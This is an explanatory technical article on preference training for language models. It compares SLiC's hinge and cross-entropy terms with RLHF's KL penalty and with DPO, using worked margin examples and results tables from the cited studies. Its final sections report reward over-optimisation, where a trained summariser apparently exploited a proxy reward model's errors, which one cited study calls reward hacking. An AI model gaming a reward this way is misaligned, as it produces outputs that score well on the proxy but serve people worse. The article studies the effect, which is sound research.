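# How sequence likelihood calibration limits drift: the hinge margin and the cross-entropy term

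## Background: preference training with and without a KL penalty

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains a language model to give the better of two outputs a higher probability. Its loss has two terms. A hinge term widens the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities until it reaches a set size, and a cross-entropy term keeps the probability of some chosen text high, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point. Google researchers introduced SLiC in 2022 and adapted it to human preferences in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF instead keeps the model near its starting point by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

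### Models, pairs and likelihoods

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text. They then train it further on prompts paired with good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses triples of a prompt x, a preferred output y+ and a rejected output y−. Usually a human rater compares the two outputs and chooses the preferred one.

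A model writes an output one token at a time, giving each token a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole output is the product of these probabilities (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, in their survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add the logarithms instead. The sum is called the sequence log-likelihood, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For example, thirty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a log-likelihood of about −20.8 nats. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so log-likelihood alone is a poor way to compare outputs of different lengths.

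Preference losses use the log-likelihood margin, m, which is the log-likelihood of the preferred output y+ minus that of the rejected output y−. A margin of 1 nat means the model gives the preferred output about 2.7 times the probability of the rejected one, and a negative margin means the rejected output is more probable.

### Reward minus a price for drift

RLHF puts a second model between the pairs and the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each output a score r, by assuming that a rater prefers one output to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples outputs from the language model and adjusts it to make high-scoring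 ones more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, often called the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of drift. In practice, programs subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled output. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward score is usually given once, at the end of the output, while the penalty applies to every token.

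The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques and colleagues used it to train a sequence model on a reward while keeping it close to the model produced by maximum-likelihood training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They wanted to encourage varied outputs and keep the model in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where raters judged only style, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

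The second reason matters most for the comparison with SLiC. A reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, mostly between outputs that resemble the SFT model's, and a strong optimiser will find outputs that it scores wrongly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training summarisation models with PPO at a range of values of β and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose, which is called over-optimisation.

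Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in a cheaper setting, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. But at a given KL distance from the starting model, runs with a KL penalty reached no higher gold score than runs without one. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would have. They warned that this might depend on their hyperparameters, but it suggests that the benefit comes from limiting the distance, by whatever means, so a method with no KL term might also work.

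Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a cap on the distance from the reference model the consensus recipe and ask how large the cap should be. In their model, the attainable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Past roughly log M, more drift adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation, so ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M well, but used samples selected or reweighted from a fixed model instead of training a new one.

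### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. For distributions p and q over possible outputs, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ reference), which averages over the trained model's outputs. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ trained), averages over the reference model's outputs.

Take a prompt with only two possible outputs, A and B:

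| Reference model (A, B) | Trained model (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.69 nats | 3.91 nats |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

In the first two rows, the trained model almost never produces B, which the reference model produced half the time. Reverse KL is nearly the same in both rows and can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because it averages over the trained model's outputs, which rarely include B. Forward KL grows without limit as the trained model's probability of B goes to zero. In the third row, the trained model produces B half the time although the reference model almost never did, and reverse KL is the larger of the two.

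A reverse-KL ("mode-seeking") penalty mainly discourages outputs that the reference model would not have produced, while a forward-KL ("mode-covering") penalty mainly discourages the loss of outputs that it would have produced. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for training on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning corresponds to forward KL, because maximising the likelihood of example texts is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the distribution of those texts to the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) restates this standard result.

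Programs estimate the reverse KL from samples because summing over all possible outputs is infeasible. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that the penalty's effect depends on how this estimate enters training. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, as RLHF with PPO does, gives the right gradient on average when the samples come from the current model. A popular alternative, used in GRPO, puts a different estimate directly into the loss, which produces the gradient of a forward KL computed token by token instead of the reverse KL's gradient. Training with this alternative remained stable, but using the plain log-ratio in the reward gave better models on the tasks they tested.

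### DPO: the same objective as a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known optimum of the KL-regularised objective, which for any reward r is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Z(x) is intractable, but it is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference is βρ, where ρ, the log-ratio margin, is the model's log-likelihood margin m minus the reference model's margin on the same pair. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the probability that a rater prefers y+ at σ(βρ), and DPO trains the language model directly on the loss −log σ(βρ). This loss has no KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference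 Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model inside ρ. Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model, in the direct methods that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers.

### From similarity to human preference

SLiC was developed to address a different problem. Most summarisation and question-answering datasets give one target text per input, so maximum-likelihood training never compares two plausible outputs. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that models trained this way rank their own outputs badly, so searching harder for likely outputs could make the results worse.

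To fix this, they added a third training stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. They generated several candidates from the fine-tuned model for each training input and scored each by its similarity to the reference text, using the model's own internal representations of the two texts. They then trained the model to make the more similar candidate of a pair more likely than the less similar one, with a cross-entropy or KL term as a regulariser. They used no human preference data. Of the four ranking losses they tried, the pairwise hinge did best, improving on the fine-tuned model by 4.3% across four summarisation datasets, compared with 3.5% to 3.6% for the others. These gains were measured in ROUGE, which counts word overlap with the reference text, so they are weak evidence of what a reader would prefer.

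Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the machinery and replaced similarity with human preference. The full loss for one training example is

max(0, δ − log P(y+|x) + log P(y−|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x)

The first part is the hinge term, which the paper calls the calibration loss. It equals max(0, δ − m), so it is zero once the margin m reaches the target margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1.0. The second part is λ times the cross-entropy on a target text y_ref, such as a human-written summary. Neither part contains a reference model. Later papers have used the name "SLiC" for losses that change or omit one of the parts, so a result for "SLiC" is hard to interpret without knowing the exact loss.

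SLiC-HF can get its preference pairs in two ways. The "direct" version trains on the human-labelled pairs unchanged, even when other models wrote the outputs. The "sample-rank" version draws eight candidates per prompt from the SFT model and orders them with a ranking model trained on the human labels. Sampling and ranking happen before training starts. During training, the PPO system of Stiennon and colleagues used four networks of equal size (the policy, a value network, the reward model and the SFT model), whereas SLiC-HF needs only the model itself, which takes a quarter of the memory for weights.

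Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their automatic scores came from the same 11-billion-parameter ranking model that had ordered the training pairs, so the human evaluations are better evidence. The first human evaluation used 100 posts with four summaries each. Three crowd workers per post chose the best summary, and the majority vote decided the result.

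| Source of the summary | Chosen as best | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank | 73% | 3.82 |
| Human-written reference | 13% | 3.17 |
| SFT model | 5% | 3.10 |
| SFT model, further trained on its best candidates | 5% | 3.32 |

In the remaining 4% of cases the workers had no preference. A hundred posts is a small sample, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Length is a more serious concern. The SLiC-HF summaries averaged about 37 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that length explained about a third of their largest feedback-trained model's advantage over supervised learning. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, SLiC-HF still led both supervised models.

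The second evaluation compared a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from 2020. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%. The size difference somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because SLiC-HF's training also relied on the 11-billion-parameter ranking model. With a reward model of the same size instead, the preference fell to 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues also used the PPO model's existing summaries rather than tuning their own PPO run. The two SFT models performed about equally, so the larger one had no clear advantage at the start. But SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0, and at matched lengths the win rates were similar. Together, these results suggest that a much smaller and cheaper model matched the 2020 PPO system.

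## The hinge term: when it pushes and when it stops

For one pair, SLiC's hinge term is max(0, δ − m). Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters has two cases:

- When m < δ, the gradient is −[∇log P(y+|x) − ∇log P(y−|x)].
- When m > δ, the gradient is zero.

When a pair's margin m is below the target δ, gradient descent pushes log P(y+) up and log P(y−) down, each with a weight of one regardless of how far m is below δ. The hinge term's gradient is zero once m exceeds δ. At exactly m = δ the loss has a corner, where training software normally uses a gradient of zero.

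Here are three pairs with δ = 1, the value in SLiC-HF:

| Margin m | What it means | Hinge loss | Weight of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Rejected output 20 times as probable | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Preferred output 2.5 times as probable | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | Preferred output 7.4 times as probable | 0 | 0 |

The pair at −3 must rise 4 nats to reach the target margin of 1. The hinge depends only on the difference between log P(y+) and log P(y−), so the first can rise by 4, the second can fall by 4, or the two changes can add up to 4. Suppose each update on a pair raises its margin by 0.5 nats. Eight updates bring this pair to the target, and a ninth has no effect. The pair at 0.9 goes to 1.4 in one update and stays there, because the hinge's slope is zero above 1.

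Logistic losses such as DPO's give each pair a weight that shrinks smoothly as the margin grows and never reaches zero. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this weight is related to the hinge's. It starts from SimPO, a logistic loss on the average log-probability per token, which weights a pair by σ(β(γ − M)), where M is the margin per token, γ is the target and β sets the steepness. For a pair 0.1 nats per token above the target, the weight is 0.48 at β = 1, 0.27 at β = 10 and 0.00005 at β = 100. In the limit it becomes the hinge's weight, which is one below the target and zero above it. RePO is this limit, a hinge on M with no reference model and no cross-entropy term. In tests on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, and RePO roughly matched its best results, so ignoring well-separated pairs entirely seems to have done little harm.

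### What one nat means for a long output

The target margin in SLiC is a total over the whole output. If two 40-token outputs start out equally likely, a 1-nat margin requires only a small change. It works out to 0.025 nats per token, which can be reached by making each token of the preferred output about 2.5% more probable on average.

When the two outputs differ in length, the starting margin depends heavily on their token counts. Suppose a model gives every token a log-probability of −1, so that a 50-token output has a log-likelihood of −50 and a 40-token output has −40. If raters preferred the longer output, the pair starts at m = −10 and has to move 11 nats. If they preferred the shorter one, the pair starts at m = +10 and produces no gradient, even though both outputs have the same average log-probability per token. With an unnormalised hinge, the model will therefore tend to learn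 more from pairs in which raters preferred the longer output, which could teach it to write longer outputs.

SLiC-HF's summaries got longer, but the cause is uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the length of the summaries kept growing and did not converge. Summaries from the checkpoint they chose averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model. They suspected that training on other models' outputs caused the growth. The sample-rank version uses the same unnormalised hinge and did converge, so the hinge cannot be the whole explanation. Raters may also have preferred longer summaries.

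Length-normalised versions divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. In the example above, both outputs then score −1, so their difference starts at zero whichever one was preferred. The division also scales down the gradient, so each token of a 50-token output gets a weight of 1/50. The target is now measured per token as well. Wu and colleagues choose γ between 0 and 1 nat per token. For two 40-token outputs, RePO's target of 0.4 is 16 nats in total, and meeting it would make the preferred output about 9 million times as probable as the rejected one. This is much stricter than SLiC-HF's target of 1.0.

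Even without normalisation, the same value of δ can be stricter on one dataset than on another. In their final 2022 experiments, which combined the pairwise hinge with a KL regulariser, Zhao and colleagues used a target margin of 10 nats for all eight tasks. The target texts average about 50 words in the CNN/DailyMail news summaries and about 10 in the question-writing task. The margin is therefore about 0.2 nats per word for the summaries and 1 nat per word for the questions.

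Calibration may reduce the problem by making likelihoods more comparable across lengths. Beam search, which looks for the most probable output, usually needs length normalisation to work well. Without it, the 2022 fine-tuned models lost 5.15% in ROUGE. Calibrated models hardly needed it, gaining 3.42% over the normalised fine-tuned baseline with normalisation and 3.31% without. Zhao and colleagues list the calibration loss in this test only as "best", so the result may not be specific to the hinge.

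### Saturated pairs still move

Saturation is a property of one pair at one moment. All pairs share the model's parameters, so an update for one pair changes the margins of the others. For a small step with learning rate η, the margin of a saturated pair i changes by approximately

Δmᵢ ≈ η [ Σⱼ ∇mᵢ · ∇mⱼ + λ Σₖ ∇mᵢ · ∇log P(y_ref,k) ]

The first sum runs over the pairs still below the target margin, and the second over the target texts of the cross-entropy term. Pair i's own hinge does not appear in either sum. If the total is positive, the pair's margin grows further past the target, and its hinge does not oppose this. If the total is negative, the margin shrinks, and once it drops below δ, the pair's own gradient returns at full weight.

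The cross-entropy term keeps raising log P(y+) and widens the margin if its target text is the preferred output or something like it, but it narrows the margin if the target text resembles the rejected output. When every pair is saturated, only the cross-entropy term still trains the model.

In a RePO run with γ = 0.4, Wu and colleagues found that the share of saturated pairs, which have no effect on training, rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400, out of 467 steps. Preference training often makes only one pass over the data, as in the *SLIME* experiments (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026). Each pair then supplies at most one update, so a long series of small updates on that pair cannot close a gap of 4 nats. Most of the change in its gap must come from updates on other pairs, and the hinge mainly serves to skip pairs the model already ranks well.

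Contradictory labels can prevent saturation. If the data contain the same two outputs in both orders, one copy has zero loss only when m ≥ 1 and the other only when m ≤ −1. Between those values the two gradients cancel. With two votes for one output and one for the other, the majority moves the margin up to 1. Past that point only the dissenting copy has a gradient, and it pulls the margin back. A nine-to-one split also ends at a margin of 1, so the final margin reflects which output most raters preferred but not the size of the majority.

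### The four calibration losses of 2022

The losses that Zhao and colleagues compared in 2022 owe much to an earlier method for summarisation. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that a summarisation model gave the best of its candidates, as measured by ROUGE, a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time. Their training raised this to 79.6%. They scored each candidate by its log-likelihood divided by a power of its length, and used a hinge over the ranked candidates that required a larger gap in score for a larger difference in rank.

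Liu and colleagues also added cross-entropy on the reference summary, because a model trained on the hinge alone could rank summaries but no longer write them. On CNN/DailyMail, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 44.3 to 47.8 as they increased the hinge's weight relative to cross-entropy from 0 to 100, then fell to 46.8 at a weight of 1,000.

SLiC kept the ranked candidates and the added regulariser, but ranked the candidates by its own similarity score s instead of ROUGE. The four losses are below, with candidates numbered from most to least similar. Zhao and colleagues write the constant δ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

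| Loss | Formula | Gain over the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | max(0, δ − log P(y+) + log P(y−)) | 4.27% |
| Margin | max(0, δ(s+ − s−) − log P(y+) + log P(y−)) | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | Σ_{i<j} max(0, δ(j − i) − log P(yᵢ) + log P(yⱼ)) | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | −Σᵢ sᵢ P(yᵢ) / Σₖ P(yₖ) | 3.47% |

The rank loss is the hinge that SLiC-HF later used, with the same target gap for every pair. The margin loss sets a target gap proportional to the difference in similarity, so two candidates with nearly equal similarity need almost no separation.

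The list-wise loss is BRIO's without the length normalisation. It requires a gap of 3δ between the first and fourth candidates, while the rank loss requires only δ. But training finishes at the same point under both losses, when every neighbouring pair in the list is at least δ apart. Those gaps add up to at least 3δ between the first and fourth candidates, and the rank loss also requires them once training has sampled all the pairs. Before that point, the losses differ in how strongly they push each pair apart.

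Expected reward has no target margin. With two candidates, its slope with respect to m is −(s+ − s−)σ(m)σ(−m), so the size of the push is the similarity difference times 0.25 at m = 0, 0.10 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = −3. The push is therefore weak on badly misranked pairs, where the hinge has its full weight, and it never reaches zero on correctly ordered pairs.

The gains in the table are averages over four summarisation datasets, for a model with about 500 million parameters and cross-entropy as the regulariser. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, and also δ where the loss has one. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact similarity scores. The evidence for this is thin, because the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four on the Reddit dataset and the best and worst losses differ by 0.8 percentage points overall. Elsewhere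 in the paper, the gain from expected reward with the same listed settings ranged from 3.20% to 3.96%, presumably because other hyperparameters differed between the comparisons. All four losses worked in the ablation, but it gives little reason to think that the hinge is inherently better, though the rank and margin losses need less memory than the two that process a whole list.

### Choosing a fixed margin

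No theory gives a value for δ, so researchers choose it by trial. For the same hinge, they used 10 nats in the final runs of 2022 and 1 nat in SLiC-HF.

Training also requires more separation than the number suggests, because margins add up along chains of pairs. SLiC-HF's ranking model orders eight candidates by a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs. The winner beat the other finalist, which beat a third candidate in the semi-final, which beat a fourth in the first round. With δ = 1, satisfying those three pairs puts the winner at least 3 nats above the fourth candidate.

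Wu and colleagues tested six values of γ from 0 to 1 nat per token. The average margin over the training pairs rose with γ, but win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, first improved and then fell. This pattern is typical of over-optimisation and suggests that the target margin can limit over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues propose monitoring training with the average margin instead of KL divergence because it takes less compute. They did not measure KL divergence in these runs, so it is still unclear how closely the two are related.

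They also tried changing γ during training. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 gave better results than a fixed value, while schedules that stayed high (1.0 to 0.8) or low (0.0 to 0.2) did worse. Their explanation is that the model benefits from strong updates early but overfits if the updates stay strong.

### Margins that adapt to the pair

The margin and list-wise losses of 2022 already vary the target margin from pair to pair, using scores or ranks fixed before training. *BRIDO* (2025), a variant of BRIO that aims to reduce hallucination, describes the same two options. Other recent methods set the margin from the model's current state or from a separate reward model, and many of them keep pushing the pair apart after the margin is reached.

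*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) computes each pair's target margin, m, from the current batch. Let r be a pair's margin per token multiplied by a constant β, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch. Then m is zero if r is above the mean, and β·exp(μ(μ − r)/s) if r is below it, assuming μ is positive in the second case. The loss is logistic, −log σ(r − m), so the weight on the pair is σ(m − r).

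For example, with a batch mean of 2 and β = 3, roughly the best value in AMaPO's tests, a pair just below the mean has a weight of 0.73 and a pair just above it has a weight of 0.12. The push drops sharply at the mean but does not end. AMaPO shifts a logistic curve by different amounts for different pairs. Because the dividing line rises with the batch mean, some pairs are always below it, however well the model separates them.

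AMaPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 26.4% to 22.0% when training started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. But the benefit of pushing less on well-ranked pairs is unclear. When Deng and colleagues removed the rule that sets the margin to zero for these pairs, the base model's win rate fell by 4 points. The instruction-tuned model's win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, although its score on MT-Bench, another benchmark, fell.

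*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) scales the logistic loss without shifting it. A reward model first estimates how strongly raters would prefer y+ to y−. Training then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight w, which is larger for close calls and smaller for easy pairs. The slope of the weighted loss with respect to the log-ratio margin ρ is −wβσ(−βρ), which is never zero. When the reward model agrees with the label, w lies between 0.5 and 2, so even the easiest pairs keep at least half the push they would get under ordinary DPO.

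Rho derives a finite target for each pair, but that target holds only on average over raters who sometimes disagree, so a pair with a single label has no such stopping point. For easy pairs, the derivation implies that the weighting lowers DPO's target for βρ by at most log 2 (about 0.69).

The experiments suggest that stopping contributes little to the gains. Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation data and had another language model compare its summaries with those of the untrained model. Ordinary DPO won by a net 42 to 45 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Reducing the weight of easy pairs raised this to 48–52 points, and increasing the weight of close calls raised it to 80–83.

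Some newer losses do have a true cutoff. Wu and colleagues' second method, RePO++, uses the logistic weight below the target and zero above it, so pairs close to the target no longer push as hard as distant ones. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) puts a separate hinge on each output's likelihood relative to the reference model, so the push on the preferred output and the push on the rejected one can stop independently. It uses hinges because a logistic function kept producing gradients for well-classified examples, which slowed the training of small models.

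SLIME multiplies a hinge by a logistic function. With Afanasyev and Iov's settings, this part of the loss is max(0, 1.5 − m) · σ(−2.5(m − 1)). Its push is about 1 for a pair at m = −3, rises to about 1.2 near m = 0.3, and falls to 0.22 just before the cutoff at m = 1.5, where it drops to zero. Pairs past the cutoff still change the model through two other terms in SLIME. One raises the likelihood of the preferred output, and the other penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected output.

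## Raw likelihood or likelihood relative to a reference model

In the original SLiC, the hinge acts on the log-likelihood margin m. Many later papers use the same name for a different loss:

max(0, 1 − βρ)

Here ρ is DPO's log-ratio margin. The original loss is a raw hinge and this one is a relative hinge. Since ρ = m − m_ref, where m_ref is the reference model's margin, the relative hinge can also be written as

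β · max(0, m_ref + 1/β − m)

This is a raw hinge in which each pair has its own target, equal to the pair's margin under the reference model plus 1/β nats. The β in front only scales the gradient. Optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor largely cancel a constant scale, so β matters mostly through the target.

### The same three pairs under both losses

The table uses the same three pairs as before, which start at margins of −3, 0.9 and 2, with the SFT model as the reference. It shows the movement that each pair's own loss would produce, ignoring the effects of other pairs.

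| Starting margin | Raw hinge, δ = 1 | Relative hinge, β = 0.1 | Relative hinge, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | moves 4, stops at 1 | moves 10, stops at 7 | moves 1, stops at −2 |
| 0.9 | moves 0.1, stops at 1 | moves 10, stops at 10.9 | moves 1, stops at 1.9 |
| 2 | does not move | moves 10, stops at 12 | moves 1, stops at 3 |

The raw hinge does not move the third pair, and it moves the other two only by their shortfalls, which total 4.1 nats. Under the relative hinge, ρ starts at zero for every pair, so no pair begins saturated. At β = 0.1, each pair must move 10 nats, however well the SFT model already ranked it. In the third pair, the preferred output starts out 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one, and the loss keeps raising this ratio until it reaches about 163,000.

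Including a reference model caps the movement that any one pair's loss can require at 1/β nats, but it doesn't necessarily reduce movement. The raw hinge has no cap. If a pair starts at −30, perhaps because the preferred output is much longer, the raw hinge requires 31 nats of movement, while the relative hinge still requires 10. The relative hinge also removes the effect of length on the starting point, because a pair starts at zero whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter output.

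However, a pair can meet its relative target and still be in the wrong order. In the last column, the first pair stops at −2, where the rejected output is still 7.4 times as probable as the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for DPO and describes a region where the model's margin is above the reference model's but still negative, so the loss has fallen although the model still favours the rejected output. DPO keeps pushing in that region, though more weakly, whereas the relative hinge stops at its target. At β = 0.1, the hinge stops with the order still wrong only for pairs that start below −10.

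Whether this is a fault is debatable. Yang and colleagues point out that the optimum of the RLHF objective, which sets the margin at m_ref + (r+ − r−)/β, can also leave a pair in the wrong order. When the difference in reward is small compared with the penalty for drift, correcting the order would lower the objective. But a model generates text from its likelihoods, not from their ratio to the reference model's. SLiC was originally meant to make those likelihoods rank outputs correctly, which the relative hinge does not ensure.

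### SLiC as a support vector machine, DPO as logistic regression

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposed the relative hinge as an improvement on SLiC. All six SLiC-HF authors worked on the paper (its Liu is not the Liu who wrote BRIO). It treats preference training as classification, where the sign of a score computed from two outputs predicts which one raters preferred. The score is γρ, which comes from DPO's derivation, and γ plays the role of DPO's β.

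Training this score with the loss −log σ(γρ) is logistic regression and is exactly DPO. Training it with max(0, 1 − γρ) uses the loss of a support vector machine (SVM), which is zero for examples the classifier already gets right by a sufficient margin. SLiC is only "almost" an SVM because its score, γm, leaves out the reference model. Liu and colleagues call the version with the reference model hinge-norm, and they call DPO's loss sigmoid-norm.

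The analogy is incomplete because a standard SVM also penalises large weights, so training finds the smallest weights that achieve the margin. Hinge-norm has no such penalty, so every model that meets all the targets has zero loss, however far it is from the reference model.

Using ρ gives the hinge a formal link to RLHF. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that minimising a loss on βρ is equivalent to fitting a reward model with the same loss and then finding the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The theorem covers hinge-norm as well as DPO, but it applies to exact global minimisers, and ordinary training may stop well before reaching one.

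### Nine combinations of loss and data

Liu and colleagues tested the raw hinge, hinge-norm and sigmoid-norm, each with three sources of preference pairs. The trained model had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model labelled any newly sampled pairs. The tasks were the Reddit summaries used for SLiC-HF and a set of dialogues in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply. The sources of pairs were:

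- **Direct:** the human-labelled pairs, unchanged.
- **SFT samples:** outputs drawn from the SFT model.
- **Rejection samples:** eight outputs selected from 64 SFT samples, with a bias towards high scores.

In rejection sampling, a program accepts a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/0.5), where r is the candidate's score and r_max is the best score among the candidates not yet accepted. A candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance on each pass. The accepted outputs approximate samples from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so the model trains on pairs of outputs similar to those it should eventually write.

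All three losses used γ = 0.05. This gives the two hinges a target margin of 1/γ, or 20 nats, compared with 1 nat in SLiC-HF. A raw margin of 20 nats makes the preferred output about 485 million times as probable as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues describe the raw hinge on SFT samples as almost the same as SLiC, with two tiny differences: they dropped the cross-entropy term, which had barely changed their results, and they did not rank candidates by a knockout tournament. They do not list the much higher target margin, which may matter more than either.

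With a target of 20, the raw hinge requires the three example pairs to move 23, 19.1 and 18 nats, while hinge-norm requires each to move 20. The raw hinge therefore nearly loses its distinctive feature of leaving well-ranked pairs alone. Liu and colleagues also tried γ = 0.005 and γ = 0.5, equivalent to hinge targets of 200 and 2 nats, and found that 0.05 gave the best win rate. They did not test SLiC-HF's target of 1.

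The results below are percentage win rates against the human-written summary or the reply that raters preferred. The "proxy" is the 11-billion-parameter ranking model. The "gold" judge is a larger model trained on the same human comparisons. The "prompted" judge is PaLM 2-L, a general language model given a few worked examples but not trained on the comparisons.

| Pairs | Loss | Reddit: proxy | Reddit: gold | Reddit: prompted | Dialogue: proxy | Dialogue: gold | Dialogue: prompted |
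|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | sigmoid-norm (DPO) | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| Direct | raw hinge | 86.9 | 79.8 | 60.5 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 15.7 |
| Direct | hinge-norm | 83.9 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 37.2 | 22.9 |
| SFT samples | sigmoid-norm | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| SFT samples | raw hinge | 90.2 | 80.2 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 54.6 | 30.7 |
| SFT samples | hinge-norm | 88.0 | 76.6 | 68.5 | 82.4 | 56.6 | 36.0 |
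| Rejection samples | sigmoid-norm | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| Rejection samples | raw hinge | 93.4 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 32.6 |
| Rejection samples | hinge-norm | 92.8 | 83.5 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 57.8 | 38.6 |

On dialogue, the source of the pairs mattered more than the loss. Switching from direct pairs to SFT samples added 13 to 16 points with the prompted judge, while the best and worst losses on the same pairs differed by 8 or 9 points. Hinge-norm and sigmoid-norm were close on Reddit, and sigmoid-norm led by 1 to 4 points on dialogue with the prompted judge. So once both losses include the reference model, replacing the logistic function with a hinge changes little.

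The raw hinge did worse than hinge-norm with the prompted judge in all six comparisons. The gap was 5 to 7 points on dialogue but 1 to 2 on Reddit when the pairs came from sampling. Length might explain the difference, though this is a guess because the study does not report output lengths. If dialogue replies vary more in length than short summaries do, their raw margins start further from zero, and the change the raw hinge requires varies more from pair to pair.

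### Did the raw hinge over-optimise?

On Reddit, the raw hinge had the highest proxy score with every source of pairs and the lowest score from the prompted judge. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The same pattern appeared when they trained on Reddit preferences and tested on CNN/DailyMail news summaries. With rejection samples, the raw hinge scored 71.6% on the proxy and hinge-norm scored 69.8%, but with the prompted judge the scores were 35.5% and 42.2%. Liu and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its proxy score, which favours checkpoints that exploit the proxy's errors.

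This reading is harder to support because the gold judge also ranked the raw hinge first on Reddit with every source of pairs. But the gold judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy, so the two may share biases, such as favoring long summaries. The prompted judge may be biased toward short summaries, since some of its worked examples praise concise ones. On dialogue, all three judges ranked the raw hinge last.

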